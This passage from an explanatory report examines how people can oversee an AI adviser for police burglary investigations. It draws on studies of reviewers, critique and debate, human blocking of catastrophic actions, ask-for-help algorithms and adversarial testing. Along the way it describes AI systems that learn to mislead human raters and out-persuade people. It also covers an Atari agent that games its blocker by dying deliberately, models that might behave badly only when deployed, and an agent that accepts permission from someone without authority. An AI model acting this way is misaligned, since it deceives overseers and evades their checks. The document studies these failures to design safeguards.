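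MONA does not prevent a single step from fooling the reviewer, so the adviser is still rewarded for a plan that merely sounds convincing. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for a reviewer to evaluate accurately, which assumes that steps can be made that small.

### Is judging easier than doing?

All of these methods assume that people can judge a good plan more easily than produce one. Farquhar and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it is often true. Finding a burglar among 125,000 residents may take weeks, but one call to an employer can show that a particular man was at work. A reviewer can also check a claim that a car passed a certain camera at 2.10 p.m. by looking at the picture.

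Reviewers have a much harder time judging a plan when its fault is an omission. In the simulated street shooting, Claude Fable 5.1 discarded the shooter's phone at its first filter and then reasoned about the people who remained. A reviewer reading that reasoning would have seen plausible remarks about phones, guns and distances, and would have had to question the time window and repeat the search to discover that the shooter was missing from the list. The claim that nobody else could have done it covers the whole city, unlike a claim that one man was at the house, so checking it can take as much work as the original investigation.

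A persuasive account makes omissions harder to notice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The AI systems moved people's agreement with a political position 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

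The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Listeners were poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

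These were members of the public discussing policy, with no duty to check anything, so detectives reviewing a file should do better. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that helps little when a supervisor approves an arrest the same afternoon. The practical lesson is to limit the length of an adviser's plans and have it link every claim to a record that the reviewer can open. The limit removed the AI's advantage over the debaters, although the slower AI still changed people's minds.

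Training a model on human approval can unintentionally teach it to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models this way, then gave people a few minutes per question to judge the answers. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

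### When experts defer to the machine

Even without a persuasive argument, experts can go wrong simply because a machine has offered an answer, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans, each with a suggested category that they were told came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

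| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group followed the machine's wrong suggestions on many scans. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of the suggestions wrong, a far higher rate than in any product a hospital would buy. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen a hundred correct suggestions has little reason to doubt the next one.

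A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's may resist this better. A detective could write down the main suspects and the obvious checks, then open the adviser's plan and compare the two. This takes longer, so the police lose part of the saving they bought the adviser for.

### What police reviewers catch

American police already review AI output every day. Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, uses a language model to draft reports from camera audio, and officers edit and sign them. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error from an Australian test on a past case. The tool wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although she said in the recording that there were no threats. An officer found the mistake by checking the draft against the footage.

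Such checking takes time, and in one trial of AI-drafted police reports, it was not much easier than writing the reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes the randomised trial, which involved 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Axon's publicity had quoted an officer who said the tool saved 82% of report-writing time. The trial found no significant saving across 755 reports, and neither did an analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year. Ian Adams, who led the trial, told WXYZ that officers had to spend time verifying the drafts and correcting mistakes (*Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

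The officers' impressions were more favourable. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey of the department, in which 48% of the officers who had used the tool believed it saved them time. Supervisors thought the reports had become better and more complete.

A blinded experiment by Adams and others found otherwise. Eighty reports from the trial, 20 of them drafted with AI, were given to 92 senior officers who had approved reports for an average of about 22 years. The officers did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They saw no difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. Adams told the ACLU that the effect would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

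The reviewers had no footage to compare with the reports, so this is evidence about perceived accuracy, and the statistical support is modest (p = 0.038). The approval rates are more telling. Draft One works from a transcript, so it misses whatever an officer saw but nobody mentioned. Reviewers rated its reports as less complete but approved only about 22% of reports in both groups, so an adviser trained on those approvals would have learned nothing about completeness.

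Axon offers safeguards against careless review, including deliberate errors that the officer must find. Every draft in a Phoenix trial contains one, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026). In Warren, Michigan, WXYZ saw a draft in which the inserted error gave the main suspect an alibi "involving a time loop". Deleting that sentence shows only that the officer looked at the page. Officers in Warren must also write at least 10% of each report themselves, which lets the software write up to 90%.

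Departments can also switch the safeguards off. Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) reports that almost all the departments whose records it obtained had done so. EFF, an American digital-rights group, found that people often can't tell afterwards which parts of a report the AI wrote, so they can't measure how much officers corrected.

According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, an Arizona court commissioner gave limited weight to an AI-assisted arrest narrative because it did not explain how much the software had contributed. The commissioner released a drunk-driving suspect in another case for a similar reason. In the first case, the officer had stated that he had reviewed the report in detail. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer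 for Massachusetts police chiefs, expects officers to check their first few drafts closely and relax after dozens of accurate ones, which is a reason to doubt statements like the officer's. This is his opinion, but it fits what happened to the radiologists.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose 5% of the adviser's plans contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 80% of those. Out of 1,000 plans, 50 are faulty, the reviewer stops 40, and 10 (1%) get through. A second reviewer who also catches 80%, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, stops 8 of those 10, leaving 2 (0.2%). But if the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, all 10 still get through. Two detectives from the same squad who read the same summary may miss mostly the same errors.

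Comparing two reviewers' findings won't necessarily reveal that both missed the same faulty plans. Suppose 50 plans are faulty and each reviewer finds 40. If 32 of their findings overlap, a standard formula from wildlife surveys correctly estimates the total as 40 × 40/32 = 50. If both find the same 40, the formula gives 40 × 40/40 = 40, and their perfect agreement looks like proof that they missed nothing, even though they missed 10.

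Planted errors give a better measure if they are realistic. The developer could take sound plans and shift a phone record by an hour, delete an alternative suspect or attribute a statement to the wrong witness. If the reviewer finds 160 of 200 such errors, the catch rate is 80%. The developer should report this rate separately for each kind of error, because a reviewer might spot 90% of the wrong times but only a third of the missing suspects. The altered plans must stay out of live cases.

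Any catch rate also becomes outdated as the adviser learns, because training on the reviewer's grades discourages only the errors the reviewer notices. Suppose that after a year only 3% of plans contain a serious error, but all of these errors are of kinds the reviewer misses. Then 30 bad plans in 1,000 get through instead of 10, while the reviewer finds no faults and probably concludes that the adviser has become very good.

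### Using AI to help the reviewer

Because human reviewers miss so many faults, many researchers want AI systems to help them review. The simplest method is critique, in which a model lists the faults in another model's work and a person decides whether they are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. People preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

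A critic can learn to locate errors even if nobody labels the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to judge finished work. They were rewarded only for correct overall verdicts, but they also became better at finding the first mistake. The average improvement was smaller on the work of AI agents (2.5 to 5.4 points) than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail by omitting an action, gathering too little evidence or searching unproductively, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find. An AI critic of investigative plans would therefore have most trouble with omissions, as people do.

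Debate extends critique by having two models argue for opposite answers while a person or weaker model decides between them. For example, one model might argue that the main suspect burgled the house while the other argues that he didn't. Researchers hope that a false case is easier to expose than to defend, so that the judge would only need to follow the argument and check the disputed points.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This is reassuring after Hackenburg and colleagues' results, because a skilled advocate seems to be less dangerous when facing an equally skilled opponent.

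However, the story always contained the answer, and the debaters could quote passages that a program confirmed were genuine. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Judges were reliably more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results on other tasks, such as mathematics. An investigation has features of both kinds of task. A debater can quote a bank record that the detective judging the debate hasn't read, but if neither debater has found the real burglar, the detective will be choosing between two wrong answers.

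AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the system they review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the adviser and its critic both treat a criminal record as evidence of guilt, the critic won't catch that mistake. A critic from another developer may help a little, and one that works from different evidence should help more.

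Before it sees the adviser's reasoning, the critic could search the records for people who had the opportunity but do not appear in the plan. For each one, it would show the detective a single record, such as a camera picture of another car in the street at 2.10 p.m. The detective can easily check whether that car was there, but can't check a claim that nobody else could have committed the crime.

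## Letting the system act while a person can step in

An advisory system trained on graded plans must eventually work on live cases. A person can make this safer by blocking bad actions before they take effect or by telling the system what to do when it requests help. The system can then learn from real cases without first causing the failures it needs to avoid.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

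Saunders and colleagues tried blocking in the three Atari games where large penalties had failed to eliminate catastrophes. A human overseer saw each move before it took effect. If the move would have caused a catastrophe, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. The researchers did this for about 4.5 hours, slowing the game so that they could keep up.

They then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker took over from the overseer for the next 12 to 24 hours, which ran at full speed. Because a missed catastrophe was much worse than a needless block, they set it to stop a move even when the estimated chance of catastrophe was fairly low.

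| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Road Runner was harder because the program could gain by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where points were easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the program learned to wait in the top right corner for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker had not learned to recognise that position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting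 mistakes in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A police adviser rewarded for arrests might likewise discover the kinds of bad arrest that its blocker failed to recognise.

The Blocker also had to stay on permanently. Even after the Pong program had mastered the game, it attempted about 1.2 catastrophes per 100 games. When the researchers switched off further learning, the rate fell to 0.3, and to zero when the program also stopped choosing moves partly at random. They concluded that continued training made the program forget. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. A police force that approves an adviser after a good month should therefore keep the safeguards if the adviser continues to learn.

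The human labour required is the time needed to judge one move, multiplied by the number of moves per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about once every 100,000 moves. If attempts had been that rare from the start, somebody would have had to watch for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game in which players can fall off ledges in many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that the labour would take at least a year.

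A modern adviser would be more like the careful program. If one in 1,000 of its recommendations would lead to a wrongful arrest, and a detective takes ten minutes to check each recommendation, finding 120 of these errors would take 20,000 hours. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes, perhaps after practising in simulation. A simulated city could supply thousands of wrongful arrests, but a blocker trained on them would also face a transfer gap between the simulation and real cases.

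The experiments also used only catastrophes that a person could see coming and avert at the last moment. An officer can call off an arrest at the last moment, but nothing the officer sees then shows that the suspect is innocent. The mistake may have happened days earlier, when somebody excluded the real burglar from a list.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider it better for an overseer to block a system's actions than to tell it what to do, if the overseer can recognise risky actions as they arise. But they point out that an overseer may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is too complex or unfamiliar to think of, and may not see the danger when a system proposes it. For example, a detective who would never write a program to filter a city's phone records might approve one that rules out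 the culprit. If the system asks the detective what to do instead, it gets a method that the detective understands.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Saunders and colleagues hoped that a system could call on a person only when it came near a danger or met an unfamiliar situation. They warned that the rule for when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Theorists have since proposed such rules and proved how well they work under certain assumptions. The rule from Plaut and colleagues is the most relevant to detective work because it allows for situations that never repeat exactly.

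In this model, a mentor query is a request for the mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned minus the total the system earns, when both start from the same place and each faces the consequences of its own decisions. In the Heaven or Hell problem, regret would therefore grow at every step if the system were in Hell and the mentor in Heaven.

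The system also has to apply what it learned in one case to another. Plaut and colleagues represent each situation as a point in a space with n dimensions, where similar situations are close together. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when the system takes action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action in that situation. Local generalisation is the assumption that, for any two situations s and s′,

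|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (the distance between s and s′),

where L is a fixed number. If L is 1 and two burglary files are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's decision from one to the other adds at most two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

The system then follows four steps:

1. A default learning method proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The system searches its stored cases for those in which the mentor chose that action, and finds the one closest to the current situation.
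3. If that case is within a distance ε, the system takes the proposed action. It also asks the mentor at random now and then, to improve the default method.
4. If no such case is close enough, the system asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the case.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the default method proposes interviewing a neighbour. The closest case in which the mentor did this is 0.03 away, so the system goes ahead. If the method proposes an arrest and the closest case with an arrest is 0.4 away, the system asks the mentor. It can make an arrest on its own only if the mentor made one in a very similar case.

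### How slowly the guarantee takes hold

Plaut and colleagues prove that over T decisions, total regret and the expected number of queries each grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constant and logarithmic factors. Because the exponent is less than 1, the average regret per decision and the expected share of decisions that need a query both approach zero as T grows.

The exponent comes from a trade-off between risk and queries. If the system makes about k random queries, the default method's proposals will differ from the mentor's choices roughly T/k times. Each difference adds at most Lε to the chance of a catastrophe, because the mentor chose the same action in a case no further than ε away. The total added risk is therefore about LεT/k.

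A smaller ε reduces the risk but makes more situations count as unfamiliar. When ε is 0.1, about ten stored cases cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube takes about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), which reduces the added risk to about T^(−1/(2n+2)). A catastrophe can ruin at most T decisions, so multiplying the risk by T bounds the total regret.

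The table shows the results if all the constant and logarithmic factors equal 1. Each percentage is both the share of decisions that need a query and the added risk of a catastrophe over the whole million decisions.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Bound over a million decisions | Decisions needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
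| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Even in one dimension, an adviser that made 10,000 decisions a year would need 10,000 years to reach 1%, and a burglary file surely has more than one relevant feature. These are worst-case bounds, so a real system might do much better. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge their algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect an initial set of past records could improve the bounds significantly, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space by answering queries.

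### Whether the assumptions hold for detectives

The guarantee compares the system only with its mentor. If the mentor arrests an innocent person in 2% of cases, a system that does the same has no regret. The proof also assumes that the mentor follows one consistent policy from a known family, and that the family is simple enough to learn from examples. Two detectives on different shifts may disagree about when to make an arrest, and either may change their mind after a bad case.

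Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without the requirement that the policy be learnable, any algorithm must either constantly ask the mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor can always avoid catastrophe and local generalisation holds.

The distance between situations is probably the hardest part to get right. Two burglary files could match in every respect except that one suspect was at work that afternoon. A measure that treats the alibi as one detail among a hundred would put the files close together, and the system would copy the decision to arrest from one to the other. Plaut and colleagues give a medical example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to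 place them far apart. The system needs to know only how far the current case is from the stored ones, not the full measure. But their proof requires it to calculate this distance perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar cases is still a major open problem.

The proof also assumes that the system can observe everything relevant, but case files leave out some of the reasons for detectives' decisions, such as how evasive a suspect seemed.

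Finally, the mentor has to answer before the system acts. This is reasonable for most burglaries, where a recommendation can wait until morning. There is no time to wait when a car is about to hit a pedestrian, or in some police work, such as the search for an abducted child. The developer must therefore decide in advance what the system does when nobody answers. For an arrest, the system should do nothing by default, but an urgent search needs somebody on duty with the authority to decide.

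When the algorithm queries the mentor, the mentor says only what they would do, without seeing the system's proposal. Developers should keep this feature because it guards against automation bias.

### Other rules for when to ask

Cohen, Catt and Hutter first proved a negative result about agents that are guaranteed to act optimally in the long run, given the situation they have reached, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, in case one more attempt leads to maximum reward forever. If the real environment offers no such reward, the agent will eventually either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

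Cohen and colleagues' alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor when it expects to learn more from the answer. In the limit, it earns at least as much as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked on about 7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. But Cohen and colleagues do not claim that Mentee is safe overall. When it acts on its own, it does whatever it believes will earn the most, and a mistaken belief could still lead to disaster.

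*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent. The agent ranks possible explanations of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those explanations.

Suppose the adviser gives a 90% probability to the explanation that the main suspect is guilty, 8% to the explanation that his nephew is, and 2% to others. Arresting the suspect is worth 1 point in the first case and 0.1 in the second, while waiting is worth 0.5 in both. An ordinary agent would make the arrest because its average value is about 0.91. A 95% pessimistic agent also has to consider the nephew, so it values the arrest at only 0.1 and waits. An 80% pessimistic agent would consider only the first explanation and make the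 arrest.

This agent asks for help when a random sample from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst-case estimate. Like Mentee, it at least matches the mentor in the limit and asks less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses, never be the first to cause a given kind of event. The designer doesn't need a precise definition of the event. But if the mentor causes that kind of event first, the guarantee no longer covers it. In general, the agent would also need far too much computing power to run, because it considers a vast range of possible worlds.

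Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a stronger result about rewards under narrower assumptions. The proof assumes finitely many situations and finitely many hypotheses about how the world works and how an adviser behaves. It also assumes that the adviser, who has the mentor's role here, never makes an irreparable mistake and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The system takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the adviser might take it too. Otherwise it hands the decision to the adviser.

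The system can become much better than its adviser. If the adviser is a cautious but mediocre detective who picks the best lead 5% of the time, the system can learn which leads work and pursue them consistently. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, whereas the other guarantees compare the system with its mentor. If the system plans about H decisions ahead, its total regret grows roughly as H^(3/4) and the number of delegated decisions as H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by factors that rise quickly with the number of hypotheses. The safety argument fails if the system discards the true hypothesis as too unlikely, or if the adviser sometimes makes a wrongful arrest, as real detectives do.

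A developer can use the idea of pessimism without the full mathematics. Before recommending an arrest, the adviser could list the explanations that fit the evidence and ask a detective for help if the arrest would be wrong under even one plausible explanation. This works only if the real explanation is on the list.

### Do language models know when to ask?

A language model has no built-in measure of distance between cases, so a developer who relies on it to ask for help is mostly trusting the model's judgement. Tests of abstention give some idea of how good that judgement is, since a model could pass the cases it abstains on to a person. On KierstonBench, GPT-6 Sol's abstentions seemed fairly well targeted, but GPT-6 Luna's did not.

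A harmless change in wording could stop a model from asking for permission, just as a request for short replies undid the caution of Moon's trained model. A model may also accept permission from the wrong source, as one agent did in OpenAI's July incident. A developer should therefore check whether the model asks and whether it accepts permission from someone with no authority to give it.

The developer can test whether the adviser asks for help at the right times by counting how many of its serious errors it refers to a detective in simulated cases. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them seriously wrong, and asks for help on 100. If it asked at random, about two of the 20 errors would reach a detective. If 15 do, the requests are well targeted, but five serious errors still go unreviewed. The adviser asks for help 10% of the time in both cases, so reporting only that rate would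 hide the difference.

### Sorting investigative actions by what can be undone

A simpler safeguard is to require a person's approval for certain actions, however confident the adviser is. Which actions need approval should depend on the harm that would remain if the action turned out to be a mistake.

| Action | Harm that remains after a mistake | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Search records that police already hold | Some loss of privacy | Nobody in advance, within fixed limits and with a log |
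| Ask a shop to keep its camera footage | Almost none | Nobody in advance |
| Obtain bank or phone records | A larger loss of privacy | A detective, and a court where the law requires it |
| Question a witness or employer | A distorted memory or a damaged reputation | A detective |
| Search a home | An intrusion, and a warning to the real culprit if he lives there | A senior officer, and normally a judge |
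| Arrest a suspect | Time in custody and perhaps a lost job or home | A senior officer, and a judge unless the arrest is urgent |

Some steps that look harmless cannot be undone. Calling a suspect's employer may clear him, but the employer then learns that police suspect him. If the employer keeps electronic attendance records, a detective may be able to check them without naming the suspect. A leading question can permanently change what a witness remembers, so the adviser should not interview witnesses by itself just because talking seems safer than arresting someone.

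Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, since a shop may record over its footage while the adviser waits for approval. The adviser should be free to ask for evidence to be kept, because this preserves options without committing the police to any action.

Suppose a department handles 1,000 burglaries a year, and the adviser proposes 30 searches of police records and three interviews for each one, plus 120 arrests in total. If a detective spent ten minutes approving each action, the approvals would take 5,520 hours a year. Approving only the interviews and arrests would take 520 hours, which would leave more time to check the arrests properly.

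However, many small actions can add up to serious harm. Each search of police records may be trivial, but 200 searches about one man could build a misleading case against him while nobody investigates anyone else. The developer could require the AI adviser to stop after, say, 20 searches about the same person and explain to a detective what evidence would clear that person.

Separate software should enforce these limits, so that the adviser cannot carry out a restricted action even if it misjudges the case or another AI system tells it to proceed. The theorists want the system to need less and less help over time, but a department that makes 120 burglary arrests a year can have a person decide on every one of them indefinitely.

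## Estimating how rare serious failures are, and starting real use in stages

An AI that advises police on burglary cases may recommend a wrongful arrest even if it has passed every test. Before police rely on it, someone has to estimate how often that will happen. Passing every test is weaker evidence that such errors are rare than most people expect.

Suppose the adviser makes n independent recommendations with no serious errors. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which falls to about 5% when p is 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^(−3). The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 recommendations with no serious errors, the bound is about 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 recommendations with no serious errors, or about 47,000 with one serious error.

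A test this strict also rejects some very good systems. An adviser that errs once in 100,000 recommendations has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000. A bad system can also pass if its developer keeps trying. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of making 300 recommendations without an error, but a developer who tests ten such versions has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should therefore fix the length of the test in advance and report the results for every version.

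### What driving records show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

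Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first of those distances. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 for the human drivers and three for Waymo.

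With a count of only three, chance matters. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%, which is still strong evidence. The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker, because human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. Less serious crashes are common enough to compare by type of road user. Waymo (2026) reports that injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

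Waymo produces these figures itself, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison with human drivers is based on surface streets, so the results provide little evidence about motorways or mountain roads. The total also combines many versions of the software, so a fault in the newest version could be hard to see among hundreds of millions of miles driven by older ones.

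### Why investigations supply too few cases

A police department that makes 120 burglary arrests a year would need 250 years to collect 30,000 recommendations. After one year without a wrongful arrest, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/120, or 2.5%. The department could therefore see no wrongful arrests in its first year with an adviser that causes an average of three a year.

Pooling results would help. If all 43 police forces in England and Wales each had 120 suitable cases a year, together they would reach 30,000 cases in just under six years. But the forces keep different records and serve different places, and the developer would probably replace the adviser several times before the count was complete.

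Police also notice a car crash immediately, but they may never discover a wrongful arrest. If they discover only a share d of serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors after n clean cases rises to about 3/(dn). With 120 clean cases and one in five errors discovered, the bound is 12.5%. Nobody knows the real value of d, so an honest report would give the bound for several values.

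In a simulated city, by contrast, the designer knows about every error, and running 30,000 cases is practical. At 20 minutes each, with 100 running at once, they would take about four days. But because of the transfer gap, the resulting bound applies only to the simulated city.

### Searching for failures

Most randomly chosen cases are easy, so a random test spends most of its time on cases that the adviser would get right anyway. A developer can instead look for the cases that make it fail. This requires a judge who can recognise a catastrophic decision from a transcript, meaning a record of what the system saw and did. The transcript can describe an invented case, so the judge can start work before the system takes any real action. Training then follows these steps before each real case:

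1. An adversary, which may be a person or another AI system, invents a case file.
2. The adviser responds, and the judge reads the transcript.
3. If the decision is catastrophic, the adviser gets −1 and the adversary gets +1. Both learn from the result, and the count starts again.
4. If the adversary fails a set number of times in a row, the adviser may handle the real case.

A competent learner would eventually stop making catastrophic decisions if the adversary could try every possible case, but a real adversary can try only a tiny fraction of them. The method therefore depends on the adversary exposing the adviser's weaknesses more readily than real burglaries would.

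The judge must assess the decision as well as the outcome. A burglar could frame another man by planting his DNA and phone at the scene and hiding the stolen goods in his flat. An adviser that recommended arresting that man would be wrong, but a careful detective might make the same mistake. If the judge counted every such case as a catastrophe, only a policy of arresting nobody could pass. A more workable rule counts an arrest as catastrophic if the file gave a reason to doubt the suspect's guilt or the adviser skipped an obvious check. Under this rule, an adviser could pass every test and still occasionally have an innocent person arrested.

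*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of search in a Redwood Research project that Paul Christiano proposed. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The researchers defined a catastrophe as a new sentence that described a character being injured. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each proposed sentence was to describe an injury and blocked the risky ones.

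People paid to fool the classifier first wrote examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful ones to produce more. In the last round, the attackers used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier on the failures from each round.

The training doubled the time an attacker needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But it made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In a test of 100,033 passages, 2,447 contained a new injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Two misses in 2,447 give an upper bound of about 1 in 390 on the miss rate, so even 100,000 passages labelled by people were too few to tell whether the training had made ordinary failures rarer.

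The filter blocked any sentence whose estimated risk of injury was above roughly 0.2%, which was strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the model could generate another sentence. A detective looking for one burglar has far fewer alternatives, and a filter this strict would probably block many correct leads.

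Ziegler later called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The attackers had relied on a handful of strategies, and other attacks probably still worked. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they tried different approaches and found more blatant failures than the attackers had. The team came to think its first announcement had been too positive.

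Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury, because it filled the tests with ambiguous cases. He recommended testing against a narrow definition of catastrophe and training against a wider one, which leaves a safety margin. For the burglary adviser, the narrow definition might cover only recommendations to arrest someone whom the available records clear. Training could penalise every arrest recommendation made before an alibi check.

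In the same interview, Ziegler described two ways a system that behaved well in training could still fail. It might misbehave only when it had clear evidence that it was in real use, or it might fail at random, too rarely for a test to catch. An adversary may find the first kind of failure by inventing the right situation, but the developer has to estimate very small probabilities to address the second.

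### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 varied answers to each. Similarly, a model that makes a sound recommendation from a case file in one test may make a wrongful accusation from the same file on the thousandth attempt.

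Generating 10,000 answers for every file takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that failed more often. They then corrected for the difference with importance sampling, the same method used on old records in offline evaluation.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in five. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version gives about 100 harmful answers, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. The same number of attempts from the original model would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers.

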